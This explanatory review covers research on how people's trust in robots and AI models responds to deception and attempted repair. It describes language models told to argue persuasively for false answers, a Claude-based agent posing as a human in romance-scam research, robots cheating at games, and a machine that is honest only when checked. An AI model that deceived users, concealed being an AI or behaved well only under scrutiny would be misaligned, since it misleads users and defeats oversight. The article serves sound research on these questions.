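# How people's trust in AI systems responds to discovered deception and attempts at repair

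## What does it mean to trust a machine, and to repair that trust?

Trust repair is whatever a person, a company or a machine does to win back trust after letting somebody down. Psychologists studied it between people first, and *An Exploration of Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, by Ayoub, Kerr and Villing, dates its first discussion in robotics to 2015. In a typical study, a robot or a piece of software fails in front of a volunteer and then apologises or explains, and the researchers measure how much the volunteer trusts it afterwards. The failure may be a mistake or a deception, in which the machine causes someone to hold a false belief in pursuit of some aim other than the truth. A machine can do this whether or not it is conscious. A robot that drops a box lets its owner down, but one that lies about dropping it also gives the owner reason to doubt what it says next, which is usually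 an apology.

### Trust and its three supports

Much of this research uses a definition of trust from management studies. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) define trust as a person's willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. The person expects the other party to do something that matters to them, and is willing to be vulnerable whether or not they can monitor or control that party.

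Vulnerability is the most important part of that definition. An employee may cooperate with a colleague he distrusts because he knows the manager would punish the colleague for any harm. This cooperation involves hardly any risk, so it needs no trust. Predictability isn't enough for trust either. A boss who always punishes people for bringing bad news is entirely predictable, but nobody wants to bring that boss bad news.

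Why does one person trust another? Mayer and colleagues boil a long list of proposed reasons down to three:

- **Ability** is skill in some particular domain. A brilliant analyst may be hopeless with customers, so the question "do you trust them?" always needs the follow-up "to do what?"
- **Benevolence** is the belief that the other party wants to do good to the person trusting, apart from any profit in it.
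- **Integrity** is the belief that the other party sticks to principles which the person trusting finds acceptable. Consistency alone doesn't qualify: someone who faithfully follows the principle of profit at any cost has no integrity in the eyes of people who reject that principle.

Trust can depend on ability, integrity and benevolence together, and a shortage of any one can be enough to undermine it. Mayer and colleagues imagine a possible mentor who knows the company thoroughly and is scrupulously honest, but has no attachment to the junior employee who needs help. The junior employee might not confess a mistake to such a person.

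All of this was about people, specifically parties that seem to act of their own will. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, extended the idea to machines. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent, whether a person or an automated system, will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. It also renames the supports of trust. Ability becomes performance, meaning what the system does and how reliably. Integrity becomes process, meaning how the system works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Benevolence becomes purpose, meaning why the designers built it. These terms suit an autopilot better than a talking robot that makes promises, and researchers who study promise-breaking robots have tended to go back to ability, integrity and benevolence.

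### Trust, reliance and calibration

Trust is an attitude, while reliance is behaviour, such as following a machine's advice or handing it a task. Lee and See describe a chain in which beliefs about a machine shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow, which they often don't. An operator may trust an automatic controller and still work by hand because switching it on takes more effort than it saves, or because there is no time. Self-confidence and workload also affect whether people rely on a machine, whatever they think of it.

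Mayer and colleagues similarly distinguish being willing to take a risk from taking it. In their model, a person compares their trust with the risk they see, and acts only if the trust is greater. Someone could therefore stop using a robot because the next job is more dangerous, even though they trust the robot as much as before.

Trust is calibrated when it matches how trustworthy the system is, so more trust is not always better. Lee and See give examples of people trusting a system too much (overtrust) and too little (distrust). When the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit the machines could have brought.

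They also distinguish trust by what they call its specificity. A person can trust a system as a whole, or trust some of its functions and doubt others. Someone who has caught an assistant lying about its own work might reasonably still trust its arithmetic.

Ayoub and colleagues make a related distinction between trustworthiness, which is a property of the robot, and trust, which is a state of the user. An apology acts on the user, so if the robot's behaviour stays the same, a very persuasive apology moves people away from calibrated trust and towards the kind of overtrust that contributed to the grounding of the *Royal Majesty*.

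### Competence violations and integrity violations

A trust violation is an act that falls short of the expectation on which trust rested. The standard example comes from *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004), in which students played a manager hiring a senior tax accountant and watched a filmed job interview. In it, the recruiter brings up an allegation that the applicant, in her last job, filed a tax return that understated a client's capital gains. In one version she did it because she didn't know the relevant tax rules, and in the other she did it on purpose.

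The ignorant accountant has committed a competence violation, which people attribute to a lack of ability. The deliberate one has committed an integrity violation, which people attribute to dishonesty or broken principles. Lies and broken promises are integrity violations. The tax return is equally wrong in both cases, but observers see a different cause behind it, so an experimenter can keep the act the same and change only the story around it. People also have to judge the cause when a machine makes a false statement. If a robot wrongly reports that a door is locked, its owner has to decide whether it has a faulty sensor or is being deceptive.

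Esterwood and Robert's 2022 review, *A Literature Review of Trust Repair in HRI* (human-robot interaction), adds benevolence violations, in which a robot shows something like ill will towards a person. Its example is a robot that undermines one teammate to serve another. None of the 22 studies it covered had explicitly examined this kind of violation. Most experiments that separate types of violation use competence and integrity.

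### The repair strategies

A repair strategy is what somebody says or does to restore trust after a violation. For example, if a delivery robot tells a resident that a parcel is at her door when the parcel is still in the lift, the robot or the company that runs it has several ways to try to restore her trust.

| Strategy | What it does | What the robot might say |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | Accepts responsibility and expresses regret | "I'm sorry I told you the parcel was there. That was my fault." |
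| Explanation | Gives the reason for what happened | "I reported the delivery early because I was behind schedule." |
| Promise | Commits to better conduct in future | "From now on I will report a delivery only after I have made it." |
| Compensation | Offers something of value to make up for the harm | "Your next three deliveries are free." |
| Denial | Rejects the blame, often pointing to another cause | "I never reported that delivery. Something else must have changed the record." |

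Real attempts at repair usually combine strategies. In Kim and colleagues' film, the apologetic accountant admits the violation, says sorry and promises that it won't happen again. Her counterpart, who denies the violation, blames office politics and also assures the recruiter that there is nothing to worry about in future. Esterwood and Robert found that several robot studies also paired an apology with a promise or an explanation. When such a combination works, it is hard to know which part was responsible.

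### How the experiments work

In most experiments, researchers let a participant build some trust in the machine, stage a violation, have the machine attempt a repair, and measure trust again.

In *I Don't Believe You*, Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati had 82 participants each sit opposite a small humanoid robot called Echo and play ten one-minute rounds of a tablet game, shooting asteroids for points. Occasionally, one player received a power-up and chose between an "asteroid blaster", which scored points at once, and freezing the opponent's spaceship for 15 seconds. The software fixed the winner of every round in advance so that all participants had a similar game.

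Before the third round, Echo proposed a truce, saying, "I promise I won't immobilize you." It froze the participant's ship during that round anyway. Half the participants then heard "Oh no! I hit the wrong button!", which frames the broken promise as incompetence. The other half heard "Yes! You're immobilized!" After the round, Echo either apologised or denied pushing the button. The two framings and two repairs made four groups, and the researchers compared how each group treated the robot for the rest of the game and rated it at the end.

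This design cannot show whether an apology or a denial is better than nothing, because every group got one or the other. Testing that requires a no-repair condition, in which the machine commits the same violation but makes no attempt at repair. Leaving out this condition is fairly common. *Toward Study on the Effects of Robot's Humorous Apology on Human's Trust* (2026) describes a planned online experiment in which a robot makes an error while sorting boxes and then gives either a generic or a humorous apology. The experiment will be able to compare the two apologies with each other, but not with no apology.

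Measuring the same people's trust before and after an apology doesn't establish whether the apology repaired it. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025) tracked trust in a four-legged robot on mock construction tasks. They measured it at the start, then after a success, a scripted failure, a sad-faced apology and a pause for reflection. These measurements show how trust changes from stage to stage, but if it rises after the apology, the apology is only one possible cause. Irritation fades by itself, and people asked the same questions again may drift back towards their usual answers.

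Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Say trust stands at 6 on a 7-point scale, falls to 3 after a violation and climbs to 4.5 after an apology. The usual way to express recovery is to divide the points regained by the points lost:

(4.5 − 3) / (6 − 3) = 50%

In a hypothetical no-repair group, trust starts at 6, falls to 3 and drifts back up to 4 without an apology, so a third of the lost trust returns unaided. If trust in the apology group recovers to 4.5, the apology accounts for half a point of the three lost, about 17%. If the no-repair group had climbed to 5, the same apology would have done harm, which is a real possibility because repairs can backfire.

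The no-repair group also has a weakness, because people read meaning into silence. In *Silence Speaks Volumes*, Ferrin, Kim and colleagues (2007) treat reticence as a response in itself. In their account, staying quiet does nothing to dispel guilt over an integrity violation, and after a competence violation it conveys no intention to improve. A robot that lies and then says nothing may therefore seem evasive, and an apology will look better by comparison. Silence is therefore not a neutral baseline, though comparing it with an apology still shows whether it is better to speak or stay quiet.

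### Questionnaires and behaviour

The simplest way to measure trust is to ask people about it. Sebo and colleagues used the Dyadic Trust Scale, which Larzelere and Huston published in 1980 for romantic partners. People rate eight statements from 1 to 7. Woźniak, Cieślak and Janicka (2025) reprint the statements in *Validation of the Polish version of the Dyadic Trust Scale*, including "My partner is perfectly honest and truthful with me" and "My partner is truly sincere in his (her) promises". The scale covers benevolence and honesty, so it suits the study of a robot that breaks its word. None of the statements is about the partner's competence, so a robot that seems honest but useless could still score fairly well.

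The Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT) is meant to measure both capacity trust and moral trust. In the first version, people rate an agent from 0 to 7 on 16 words or phrases (Ullman and Malle, 2019, *MDMT*). Half concern capacity trust, such as "reliable" and "skilled", and half concern moral trust, such as "candid" and "has integrity". People who think a word like "principled" can't apply to a machine can tick "Does Not Fit", and the scoring leaves that item out. *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)* (Malle and Ullman, 2023) describes a second version with 20 items, which adds benevolence as a dimension.

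In principle, this measure is the right one for separating lies from mistakes, since a lie should lower the moral scores more. But Malle and Ullman report that the subscales often correlate above 0.5, so people who rate an agent low on one tend to rate it low on the others, which blurs the distinction in practice. They do cite a study in which each subscale reacted differently to information about its own topic, and they say the measure needs more validation of this sort. Ayoub and colleagues also object that a questionnaire measures trust at one moment, while trust keeps changing.

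Researchers can also measure trust by what people do. Naderi and colleagues asked participants whether they would delegate the task to the robot again. Other studies count how often people follow a machine's advice. Mayer and colleagues suggest recording how much someone checks up on the other party and counting more checking as less trust, because a person who monitors everything is declining to take the risk. Sebo and colleagues recorded how participants used the three power-ups they received after the broken promise, in rounds 4, 6 and 9. Each time, participants could freeze Echo's ship or leave it alone.

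Questionnaires and behaviour can give different results, as they did across the four groups in Sebo and colleagues' game. Timing may be part of the reason, since the first power-up came straight after the repair and the questionnaire only after the tenth round. The behaviour is also ambiguous. Freezing the robot earned participants about 58 points on average, compared with about 90 for the asteroid blaster, so choosing to freeze it looks more like revenge than caution, and a person can want revenge on a robot without expecting it to cheat again. Conversely, a worker might give a machine low marks for honesty but keep following its instructions because there is no other way to do the job.

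## Do people notice when a machine lies or cheats, and how do they react?

People are poor at noticing a machine's deception when they have only its words to go on, and much better when they can watch it break a rule they know. In Sebo and colleagues' game, people who played against the robot Echo could not easily miss its broken promise, because it left their ship frozen. A false answer to a physics question has no such visible effect. If nobody notices a lie, trust doesn't change and there is nothing to repair.

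### Advice from a model that is always wrong

The most detailed evidence comes from *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments on advice from large language models. The researchers preregistered all four, publishing their hypotheses and analysis plans before analysing any data. For each question, they gave the model an answer to defend, told it to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to say false things. When the assigned answer was wrong, the model was deceiving the participant on the researchers' orders.

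Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. They got only about half of the questions right. Each participant then discussed five of the questions with the model, for up to five minutes per question, and answered again after every chat.

In the first four chats, the model built up a track record. A helpful model always argued for the correct answer, an unhelpful model always argued for the wrong answer, and a mixed model was right half the time. In the fifth chat, the model always disagreed with the participant's original answer, and the researchers counted how often participants switched to the model's answer.

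The first two experiments were nearly identical, except that only students in the first saw the correct answer on the screen after every chat. In Experiment 1, 123 psychology students switched 95% of the time for the helpful model, 80% for the mixed one and 61% for the unhelpful one. In Experiment 2, another 128 students switched 90%, 88% and 89% of the time, respectively. Even after the unhelpful model had given four wrong answers in a row, they switched about as often for it as for the helpful one.

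The 61% needs a comparison, because the fifth question was one that the student felt very unsure about, and people who are close to guessing may change their answer without any persuasion. Jones and colleagues estimate the chance of this as

(1 − c) / 2

where c is the person's initial confidence, from 0 to 1. Someone with no confidence at all would switch half the time, and someone who was certain would never switch. Average confidence on the fifth question was 21%, which gives a chance rate of about 40%. So the unhelpful model still moved people after they had seen it get four answers wrong, but by less than the raw figure suggests.

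Experiment 3 was a harder test for the model. The researchers assigned 420 students at random to see the correct answers or not. For the fifth chat, they picked the question that each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the model always argued for the wrong answer. By chance, only about 3% of students would have switched. Roughly half of the students chatted with the model, and these are the shares who gave up their correct answer:

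| | Model had been right four times | Model had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Students saw the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| Students did not see them | 38% | 48% |

The gap between 38% and 48% could be due to chance, so the model's record had no detectable effect without feedback. With feedback, the record had a large effect, and the 21% was no longer reliably above the chance rate.

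Jones and colleagues accurately describe the top row as people learning to trust helpful models more than unhelpful ones, but all four figures count successful deceptions, because the model's last answer was always false. The 67% had seen a model be right four times, then let it talk them out of something they knew. Feedback protected students who had already met four lies, but it seems to have made students who had met none easier to deceive, since only 38% of them gave way when they couldn't confirm the model's good record. A system that is honest until it has a reason not to be would therefore benefit from users checking its early work.

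### Why feedback decided the result

A helpful model and an unhelpful one look much the same to someone who doesn't know the correct answers. For the first four chats, Jones and colleagues picked two questions the participant had confidently got right and two they had confidently got wrong. The helpful model supported the right answers and disputed the wrong ones, while the unhelpful model did the reverse. Both models therefore agreed with the participant twice and disagreed twice.

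People couldn't use their own confidence to tell who was wrong, because 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence were incorrect. In the experiment, only showing the correct answer reliably distinguished the two kinds of adviser.

Real users often have no such screen. They mostly ask chatbots about things they don't already know. The effects of bad financial or career advice can take years to appear, and by then they have many other possible causes. Questions about history or a quarrel with a friend may never get a definite answer.

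The participants could partly tell when the model was wrong. In Experiment 3, when students without feedback disagreed with the model during the first four chats, they adopted its view 81% of the time if it was right and 48% if it was wrong. Yet students who had heard only false arguments were no warier in the fifth chat than students who had heard only true ones.

In the exit survey, participants who had used the unhelpful model rated it as more deceptive, though they had followed its advice as often as other participants had followed the helpful model's. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answer, but not to conclude that the model was unreliable.

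Trust and reliance also differed when students received feedback. Students in Experiment 1 rated their likelihood of following the unhelpful model's advice in real life at 2.5 out of 7, but they followed it 61% of the time. Anyone relying on a survey of their trust would have expected them to be much more cautious.

### Telling a lie from an error

People can also notice that a model is wrong without knowing that it is lying. Jones and colleagues asked the students in Experiment 1 how likely it was that the adviser had made honest errors, and how likely it was that somebody had instructed it to argue for wrong answers. For the unhelpful model, the average ratings were 5.7 and 5.9 out of 7, so the students thought both explanations were likely. In fact, the model could have answered correctly if the researchers had let it.

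Rogers and colleagues similarly found that people take a robot's falsehood for an error. So a trust violation can be obvious even when people can't tell whether it is one of competence or integrity. They may then respond to a deceptive system by checking its work for mistakes when they should be questioning its goals.

In Experiment 4, adults recruited online took advice from either OpenAI's GPT-5 or another participant, and everyone saw the correct answers. GPT-5 won agreement in 83% of chats and the human advisers in 65%. In the final chat, human advisers persuaded 65% of people when their assigned answer was true and 33% when it was false, while GPT-5 persuaded 78% and 63%. People may be worse liars than language models, but the experiment was too small to show that the drop really is steeper for humans.

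The model had this advantage even though 94% of the people it advised guessed that it was an AI. In the first chat, before it had any track record, GPT-5 persuaded 83% of those who disagreed with it. Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in these models and lose it only when they learn about the failures.

Much of the deception's effect came from the conversation itself. In Experiment 3, 42% of the students who chatted with the model switched answers on the final question, compared with 17% of the half who saw only a one-line message naming an answer. Across the experiments, the model was more likely to succeed when its opening message flattered the participant. This is only a correlation, although it held when the researchers controlled for how the participant had opened the chat. People who rated themselves as knowledgeable about physics or probability were no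 better than others at resisting the deception, but people who enjoy effortful thinking were slightly better.

Some falsehoods are hard to defend. GPT-4.5, the model in the first three experiments, sometimes had to argue that a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would reach half of its day-10 size on day 5. (The answer is day 9.) It abandoned the false position in 54% of those chats. The researchers dropped that question from Experiment 4, in which GPT-5 did not back down once in 702 chats. On the questions that both models faced, GPT-4.5 still gave up in about 5% of the chats where it was defending a falsehood. Users who hope that a lying model will eventually contradict itself may therefore get less help from newer models.

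These results are limited because participants earned no money for correct answers and had only five short chats with the adviser, all in one sitting. People with more at stake might check more, or might learn over hundreds of conversations what they couldn't learn in five. On the other hand, the instructions warned participants that the adviser might not always be correct and told them to think critically, which is more warning than people often get when they are lied to.

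### An AI that poses as a person

A machine can also deceive people about what it is. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) studied whether a language model could do the emotional bonding in romance-baiting scams. In these scams, criminals bond with someone by text over weeks or months, then steer them into a fake investment.

In one study, 22 volunteers, mostly from a university community, chatted on WhatsApp with two partners for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each. They believed both partners were people, but one was software built mainly on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and instructed to deny being an AI. It broke its replies into short bursts, added typos and delays, kept summaries of earlier days so it could refer to them, and went offline at night.

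Some volunteers had doubts, usually because this partner seemed to know so much, but nearly all explained them away. One volunteer asked the partner whether he was using AI to write his answers, and believed him when he said he was typing between work projects. When the software forgot a volunteer's name or introduced itself a second time, an excuse such as "Sorry, I am so forgetful today" was enough. Then the researchers revealed that one of the two partners was an AI, and 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified which one.

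Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight bias, with people reinterpreting oddities they had previously excused once they knew there was an AI. A simpler reason is that, after the reveal, the volunteers only had to compare two partners and pick the more machine-like one, and guesswork alone would have got about 11 of the 22 right. During the week, they would have had to suspect without any prompting that a friendly stranger wasn't human. Both explanations suggest that the volunteers had much of the evidence all along and did not use it until somebody told them there was something to find. The correct answers on the screen gave people a similar cue in Jones and colleagues' experiments.

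Asking the machine whether it was an AI would not have helped. Gressel and colleagues gave the agent's instructions to three commercial models and asked each model five questions, including "Are you a bot?", 20 times per question. No model ever identified itself as an AI.

The volunteers trusted the disguised AI more than the human partner. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app, and 46% did so for the AI compared with 18% for the human. The evidence for this difference is weaker than the evidence that people failed to notice the AI. The sample was small, the two partners recommended different apps, and the human partners were university staff with six hours of training rather than experienced scammers. The trust scores also describe the week of chatting, so they don't measure how the discovery affected that trust. The best hint of that effect is one volunteer's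 comment afterwards: "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real."

### Cheating in plain view

Lying and cheating are much easier to notice in games, because both players know the rules and can see the moves. In *No Fair!!* (2010), Short, Hart, Vu and Scassellati had people play rock-paper-scissors against a robot that either played fairly, sometimes announced that it had won a round it had lost, or changed its hand gesture after losing so that it won.

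The players rated both cheating robots as less fair and less honest than the fair one. They also talked more to the cheating robots, according to *Perceived Agency of a Social Norm Violating Robot* (Yasuda, Doheny and colleagues, 2020), which describes the experiment. Short's group counted the words players spoke to the robot as a sign that they saw it as an agent, meaning something that acts on purpose. By that measure, changing the gesture had a stronger effect than announcing a false win.

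The difference makes sense if people are judging whether the robot is dishonest or broken. A robot that announces the wrong winner may have misread the hands, but a fault is a less natural explanation when it swaps rock for scissors after seeing the player's paper, because it has apparently registered that it is losing and responded. Jones and colleagues' students saw nothing equivalent to the changing hand, which may be why they couldn't decide between error and deceit.

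*Evidence that Robots Trigger a Cheating Detector in Humans* (Litoiu, Ullman and colleagues, 2015) used the same game to test whether it matters whom the cheating favours. In different versions, the robot changed its gesture to win, to lose, to turn its own win into a tie, or to turn its own loss into a tie. Yasuda and colleagues report that players were more likely to see the robot as an agent when it cheated to win than in any other version, both during the game and afterwards.

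All four versions break the same rule with nearly the same movement, so surprise at an illegal move can't be the whole explanation. Litoiu and colleagues argue that people have a "cheating detector", a mechanism that evolved to protect them from exploitation. Another possible explanation is that people look harder for someone to blame when things go badly for them, and losing a round is bad however it happens. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. If either is right, a machine that breaks the rules in its user's favour will attract less suspicion than one that breaks them against the user, even though it is no more honest.

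Yasuda and colleagues tested a third possibility, that people react to any breach of good manners. They had 80 people, in four groups of 20, play 30 rounds of the same game. In two of the rounds it lost, the robot changed its gesture to win, swore, insulted the player or, as a control, said it needed to stretch its hand and did so, depending on the group.

All three kinds of bad behaviour provoked emotional reactions. Swearing and insults mostly amused people, while cheating produced more anger, confusion and surprise. Players in the cheating group spoke 35% of their words during the two rounds in which the robot cheated. The equivalent figures were 10% for swearing and 15% for insults. Players in the control group spoke 6.5% of their words during the two hand-stretching rounds, almost exactly the share expected if they had talked equally in each of the 30 rounds.

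Afterwards, players rated the cheating robot as less fair and less honest than each of the others. In their written answers, they attributed more agency and intentions to it than the control group did to the hand-stretching robot. One complained that it had "rigged the game in his own favor" and had a "smug attitude", although all it had done wrong was change its hand twice. The groups were too small to show that cheating made people see more agency than swearing or insults did, so the study doesn't rule out the theory about manners. The difference in perceived honesty was clear, and honesty matters more for trust.

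### Is a cheating robot judged like a cheating person?

Ullman, Leite and colleagues (2014), in *Smart Human, Smarter Robot*, compared how people react to a human player and a robot player. They recruited 200 adults online and analysed the answers of 179. Each person watched two short videos of Battleship, a board game in which players call out shots at ships hidden behind a screen. One player, Kevin, was a man for 87 viewers and a small humanoid robot for 92. He played honestly in one video, and in the other he moved a ship out of the line of fire and called the shot a miss.

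The viewers rated Kevin from 1 to 7 on several traits, and the researchers combined fairness, honesty and trustworthiness into a single trust score. The man scored 5.38 when he played honestly and 1.88 when he cheated, while the robot scored 5.63 and 2.36. Cheating therefore lowered the man's score by 3.5 points and the robot's by 3.3, a difference well within chance, so people did not excuse the robot for being a machine.

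Cheating also made the players seem more intentional. The robot's intentionality rating rose from 4.91 to 5.29 and the man's from 5.02 to 5.81. The evidence for an overall rise is strong, but the evidence that the robot's rise was smaller is marginal. Ullman and colleagues warn that viewers may have found this item confusing, since it was just the word "intentionality" beside a scale.

The man seemed slightly less intelligent when he cheated (4.48, compared with 4.68), while the robot seemed slightly more intelligent (5.22, compared with 4.95). The researchers suspect that viewers judged each player against what they expected of its kind, so cheating looked foolish in a man and impressive in a robot. If so, the effect may have faded as people have grown used to capable machines. For people whose trust depends on both ability and integrity, catching a machine in a deception can improve their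 opinion of its ability while damaging their opinion of its integrity.

The viewers' task was easy because they had just read the rules, could see behind the screen, and saw an honest version and a cheating version one after the other, which makes most comparisons clearer. They also had nothing to lose, whereas people who are cheated themselves may do more than lower their ratings. Some of Echo's opponents retaliated when it broke its promise.

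### Which lies people excuse

Unlike cheating at a game, some lies have an obvious excuse. In *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024) asked 498 people recruited online to each read one of three short stories about a deceptive robot. The stories follow a classification by the ethicist John Danaher, who separates lies about the outside world from two kinds of deception about the robot itself.

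In the first story, a robot lies about the world. It looks after Maria, an elderly woman with late-stage Alzheimer's disease, and when she asks when her husband will be home, it says soon, although he died about three years ago. In the second, a robot hides an ability. It cleans a rented house where a guest is staying and secretly records video the whole time. In the third, a robot fakes an inner state. While helping a shop colleague named Anita carry a couch, it complains that it will be sore tomorrow, though it can't feel anything. Anita feels sorry for it and asks another worker to take over.

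Readers rated their approval from −100 to +100 and said whether the robot's behaviour was deceptive.

| Deception | Average approval | Called it deceptive | Said nobody else was deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie about the world (Maria's husband) | +22.7 | 55% | 79% |
| Hidden ability (secret recording) | −74.6 | 73% | 20% |
| Faked inner state (soreness) | −39.3 | 55% | 75% |

Readers found the lie to Maria and the fake soreness about equally deceptive, yet they approved of the lie and disapproved of the fake soreness, so they were evidently not objecting to deception as such. When Rosero and colleagues asked what might justify the robot's behaviour, 58% of those who read about Maria gave a common reason, such as sparing her feelings or preventing harm, and only 10 people said that nothing could justify it. For the secret recording, 24% gave a common reason, such as security against burglars,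 and 58 people said that nothing could justify it.

Readers disagreed widely about the lie to Maria. Its average rating was +22.7, but individual ratings had a standard deviation of 59 points, so many readers disapproved of it, some strongly. A company that relied on the average to justify building robots that tell kind lies would upset many of its customers.

The results also don't show that people generally tolerate lies about the world, because each kind of deception had only one story and the stories differ in other ways. Maria's robot lies for her benefit. The cleaning robot's recording would invade privacy even if a sign on the door disclosed it, and the shop robot's complaint leaves another worker to carry its end of the couch. A robot that lied about the world to cover up its own mistake would belong to the same category as Maria's robot, but there is no reason to expect readers to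 approve of it. Who gains from a lie may well matter more than what the lie is about, which would also fit the rock-paper-scissors results.

The story also told readers from the start what the robot was hiding, so they did not discover the deception after trusting it. Their ratings measure approval rather than trust, and someone could approve of the lie to Maria and still be less likely to believe the robot in future.

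Something close to the second story really happened. Rosero and colleagues recount how test versions of a Roomba robot vacuum captured images of people at home, including on the toilet. Contractors labelled the images for use as training data, and some of the images ended up in social media groups. The manufacturer, iRobot, pointed out that the people had accepted user agreements that allowed the recording, but this technical consent did little to make what happened acceptable.

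People also differed over whom to blame. Rosero and colleagues asked whether anyone besides the robot had been deceptive. Of the 161 readers of the recording story, 111 named the owner or manager of the house and 16 named the robot's programmer or creator, although the paper's abstract says that people saw this deception as stemming more from the designers. Most readers of the other two stories named nobody else, and those who did most often named the programmer.

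This wasn't because they thought of the robot as an independent being, since many remarked that it only did what someone had programmed it to do. Even so, 43% of those who said this about Maria's story and 62% of those who said it about the shop story did not call anybody else deceptive. The people behind a machine can therefore escape blame even from readers who know they are involved. Readers did blame them for the hidden camera, so an apology from the cleaning robot would come from a party that most readers did not hold solely responsible.

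## Why does a lie cost more trust than a mistake?

A lie damages trust more than a mistake does because it is stronger evidence about whoever is responsible. Knowledge at Wharton, the Wharton School's online business journal, gives the example of a friend who has to return a rented DVD. He might forget, or he might say he has sent it back, only for it to turn up on top of his TV. The DVD is late either way, but reliable people sometimes forget things, while honest people rarely claim to have done something they haven't.

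In 1979, the psychologists Glenn Reeder and Marilynn Brewer proposed that people judge ability and honesty differently. People assume that a skilled person can do badly on an off day but that an unskilled person can't do well, so they learn more about someone's ability from a success than from a failure. They also assume that a dishonest person will lie or tell the truth, whichever benefits them, but that an honest person won't lie, so they learn more about someone's honesty from a lie than from a true statement. In the late 1980s, John Skowronski and Donal Carlston used the term diagnosticity for how well an act distinguishes one type of person from another.

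Nagy (2023) applies this account to robots in a master's thesis, *Trust in human-robot collaboration*, and adds that people tend to generalise from a dishonest act to the rest of the relationship. A lie about one tax calculation can therefore make people doubt everything else an assistant reports.

### A worked example

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a belief. The numbers here are invented to illustrate the account.

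Say that 5% of machines are deceptive. A deceptive machine lies in 30% of its reports, and an honest one in 1%. When a user discovers one lie, the chance that her machine is a deceptive one becomes

(0.05 × 0.30) / (0.05 × 0.30 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 61%

Now say that 5% of machines are unreliable. An unreliable machine fails at 20% of its tasks, and a reliable one at 5%. After one error, the chance that the machine is unreliable becomes

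(0.05 × 0.20) / (0.05 × 0.20 + 0.95 × 0.05) ≈ 17%

The suspicion that the machine is deceptive and the suspicion that it is unreliable both start at 5%. A lie raises the first much more than an error raises the second, because a deceptive machine is 30 times as likely as an honest one to tell the lie, while an unreliable machine is only four times as likely as a reliable one to make the error.

Good behaviour then reduces the suspicion. Each honest report multiplies the odds of deception by 0.70/0.99, and each success multiplies the odds of unreliability by 0.80/0.95.

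| Good acts since the violation | Chance of deception after one lie | Chance of unreliability after one error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61% | 17% |
| 3 | 36% | 11% |
| 6 | 16% | 7% |
| 8 | 9% | 5% |
| 10 | 5% | 4% |

The lie lowers trust further than the error does, but it takes only slightly longer to undo, at about ten honest reports compared with about eight successes. After six honest reports, the user is still about as suspicious of the machine that lied as she would have been of the other machine immediately after its error.

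Honesty is also harder to verify. A success is often obvious, because the parcel has arrived or the program runs, but an honest report looks like a successful lie until somebody checks it. The table's figures are for a user who checks every report. If she caught only half of the lies, she would need about 22 apparently honest reports to bring her suspicion back to 5%, and if she caught one in ten, she would need about 115.

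Even that assumes a deceptive machine keeps lying at the same rate. If it tells the truth whenever it expects to be checked, its verified reports are no evidence of honesty, however many there are.

### What a lie adds to a selfish act

Experiments on people suggest that deception does lasting damage to trust, beyond the harm that comes with it. In *Promises and lies* (Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow, 2006), 262 people, nearly all aged 19 to 22, played seven rounds of a money game with an anonymous partner. In each round, the participant received $6 and could keep it or pass it to their partner. If passed, the money tripled to $18 and the partner decided how much to give back. The researchers measured trust mainly by whether participants passed the money.

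The researchers invented the partner and fixed its decisions in advance. It returned nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in each of the other five. In every round, participants learned the partner's decision, even if they had kept their money.

Half of the participants also received handwritten notes containing lies. The note before the first round read, "If you pass to me I'll return $12 to you." In the note before the second round, the partner promised to really return $12 this time. The other half learned that their partner had chosen not to send a message. The partners were therefore equally greedy in both groups but lied in only one.

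In the second round, the lies raised the chance of passing by 35 percentage points, although the partner had just broken the same promise. By the third round, people who had been lied to were no more or less likely to pass than those who had not. The partner then began to play fairly. Among people who received no further messages, those whose partner had only been greedy soon began passing again. Those whose partner had also lied were less likely to pass, by 15 percentage points in round 4, 30 in round 5 and 36 in round 6.

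Schweitzer and colleagues fitted a curve to these decisions to estimate where trust would eventually settle. The projected earnings imply that people would pass about 89% of the time after greed alone and about 52% of the time after greed with lies. On the final questionnaire's 1-to-7 trustworthiness scale, the partner who had only been greedy scored 3.48 and the one who had also lied scored 2.21.

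The lies also made the partner's later words less effective. Before round 3, some participants received a promise that the partner would return $9 every time. Without earlier lies, this promise raised the chance of passing in that round by 58 percentage points. Earlier lies removed nearly all of that effect. An apology for taking so much, which did not mention the lies, had no detectable effect whether or not the partner had lied.

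Schweitzer and colleagues conclude that trust harmed by deception never fully recovers, but their experiment was too short to establish this. When participants made their choice in round 6, they had seen only three fair returns. In the worked example, undoing two lies takes about 20 verified honest acts, so even someone who would eventually forgive the partner completely should still have been very suspicious. The 52% figure is extrapolated from a curve that assumes recovery levels off. The 37-point gap also compares groups of only 30 and 31 people and has a standard error of 17 points. The experiment is good evidence that trust recovers more slowly after deception, but weaker evidence that it never recovers fully.

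The gap may also exist because the people who heard lies were cheated more often. The lies persuaded them to pass their money roughly 70% of the time in the first two rounds, compared with less than half the time for those who weren't lied to. Schweitzer and colleagues point out that people who passed early, and so lost out, tended to be more trusting later. This suggests that the losses didn't cause the damage, but it may only mean that trusting people stay trusting.

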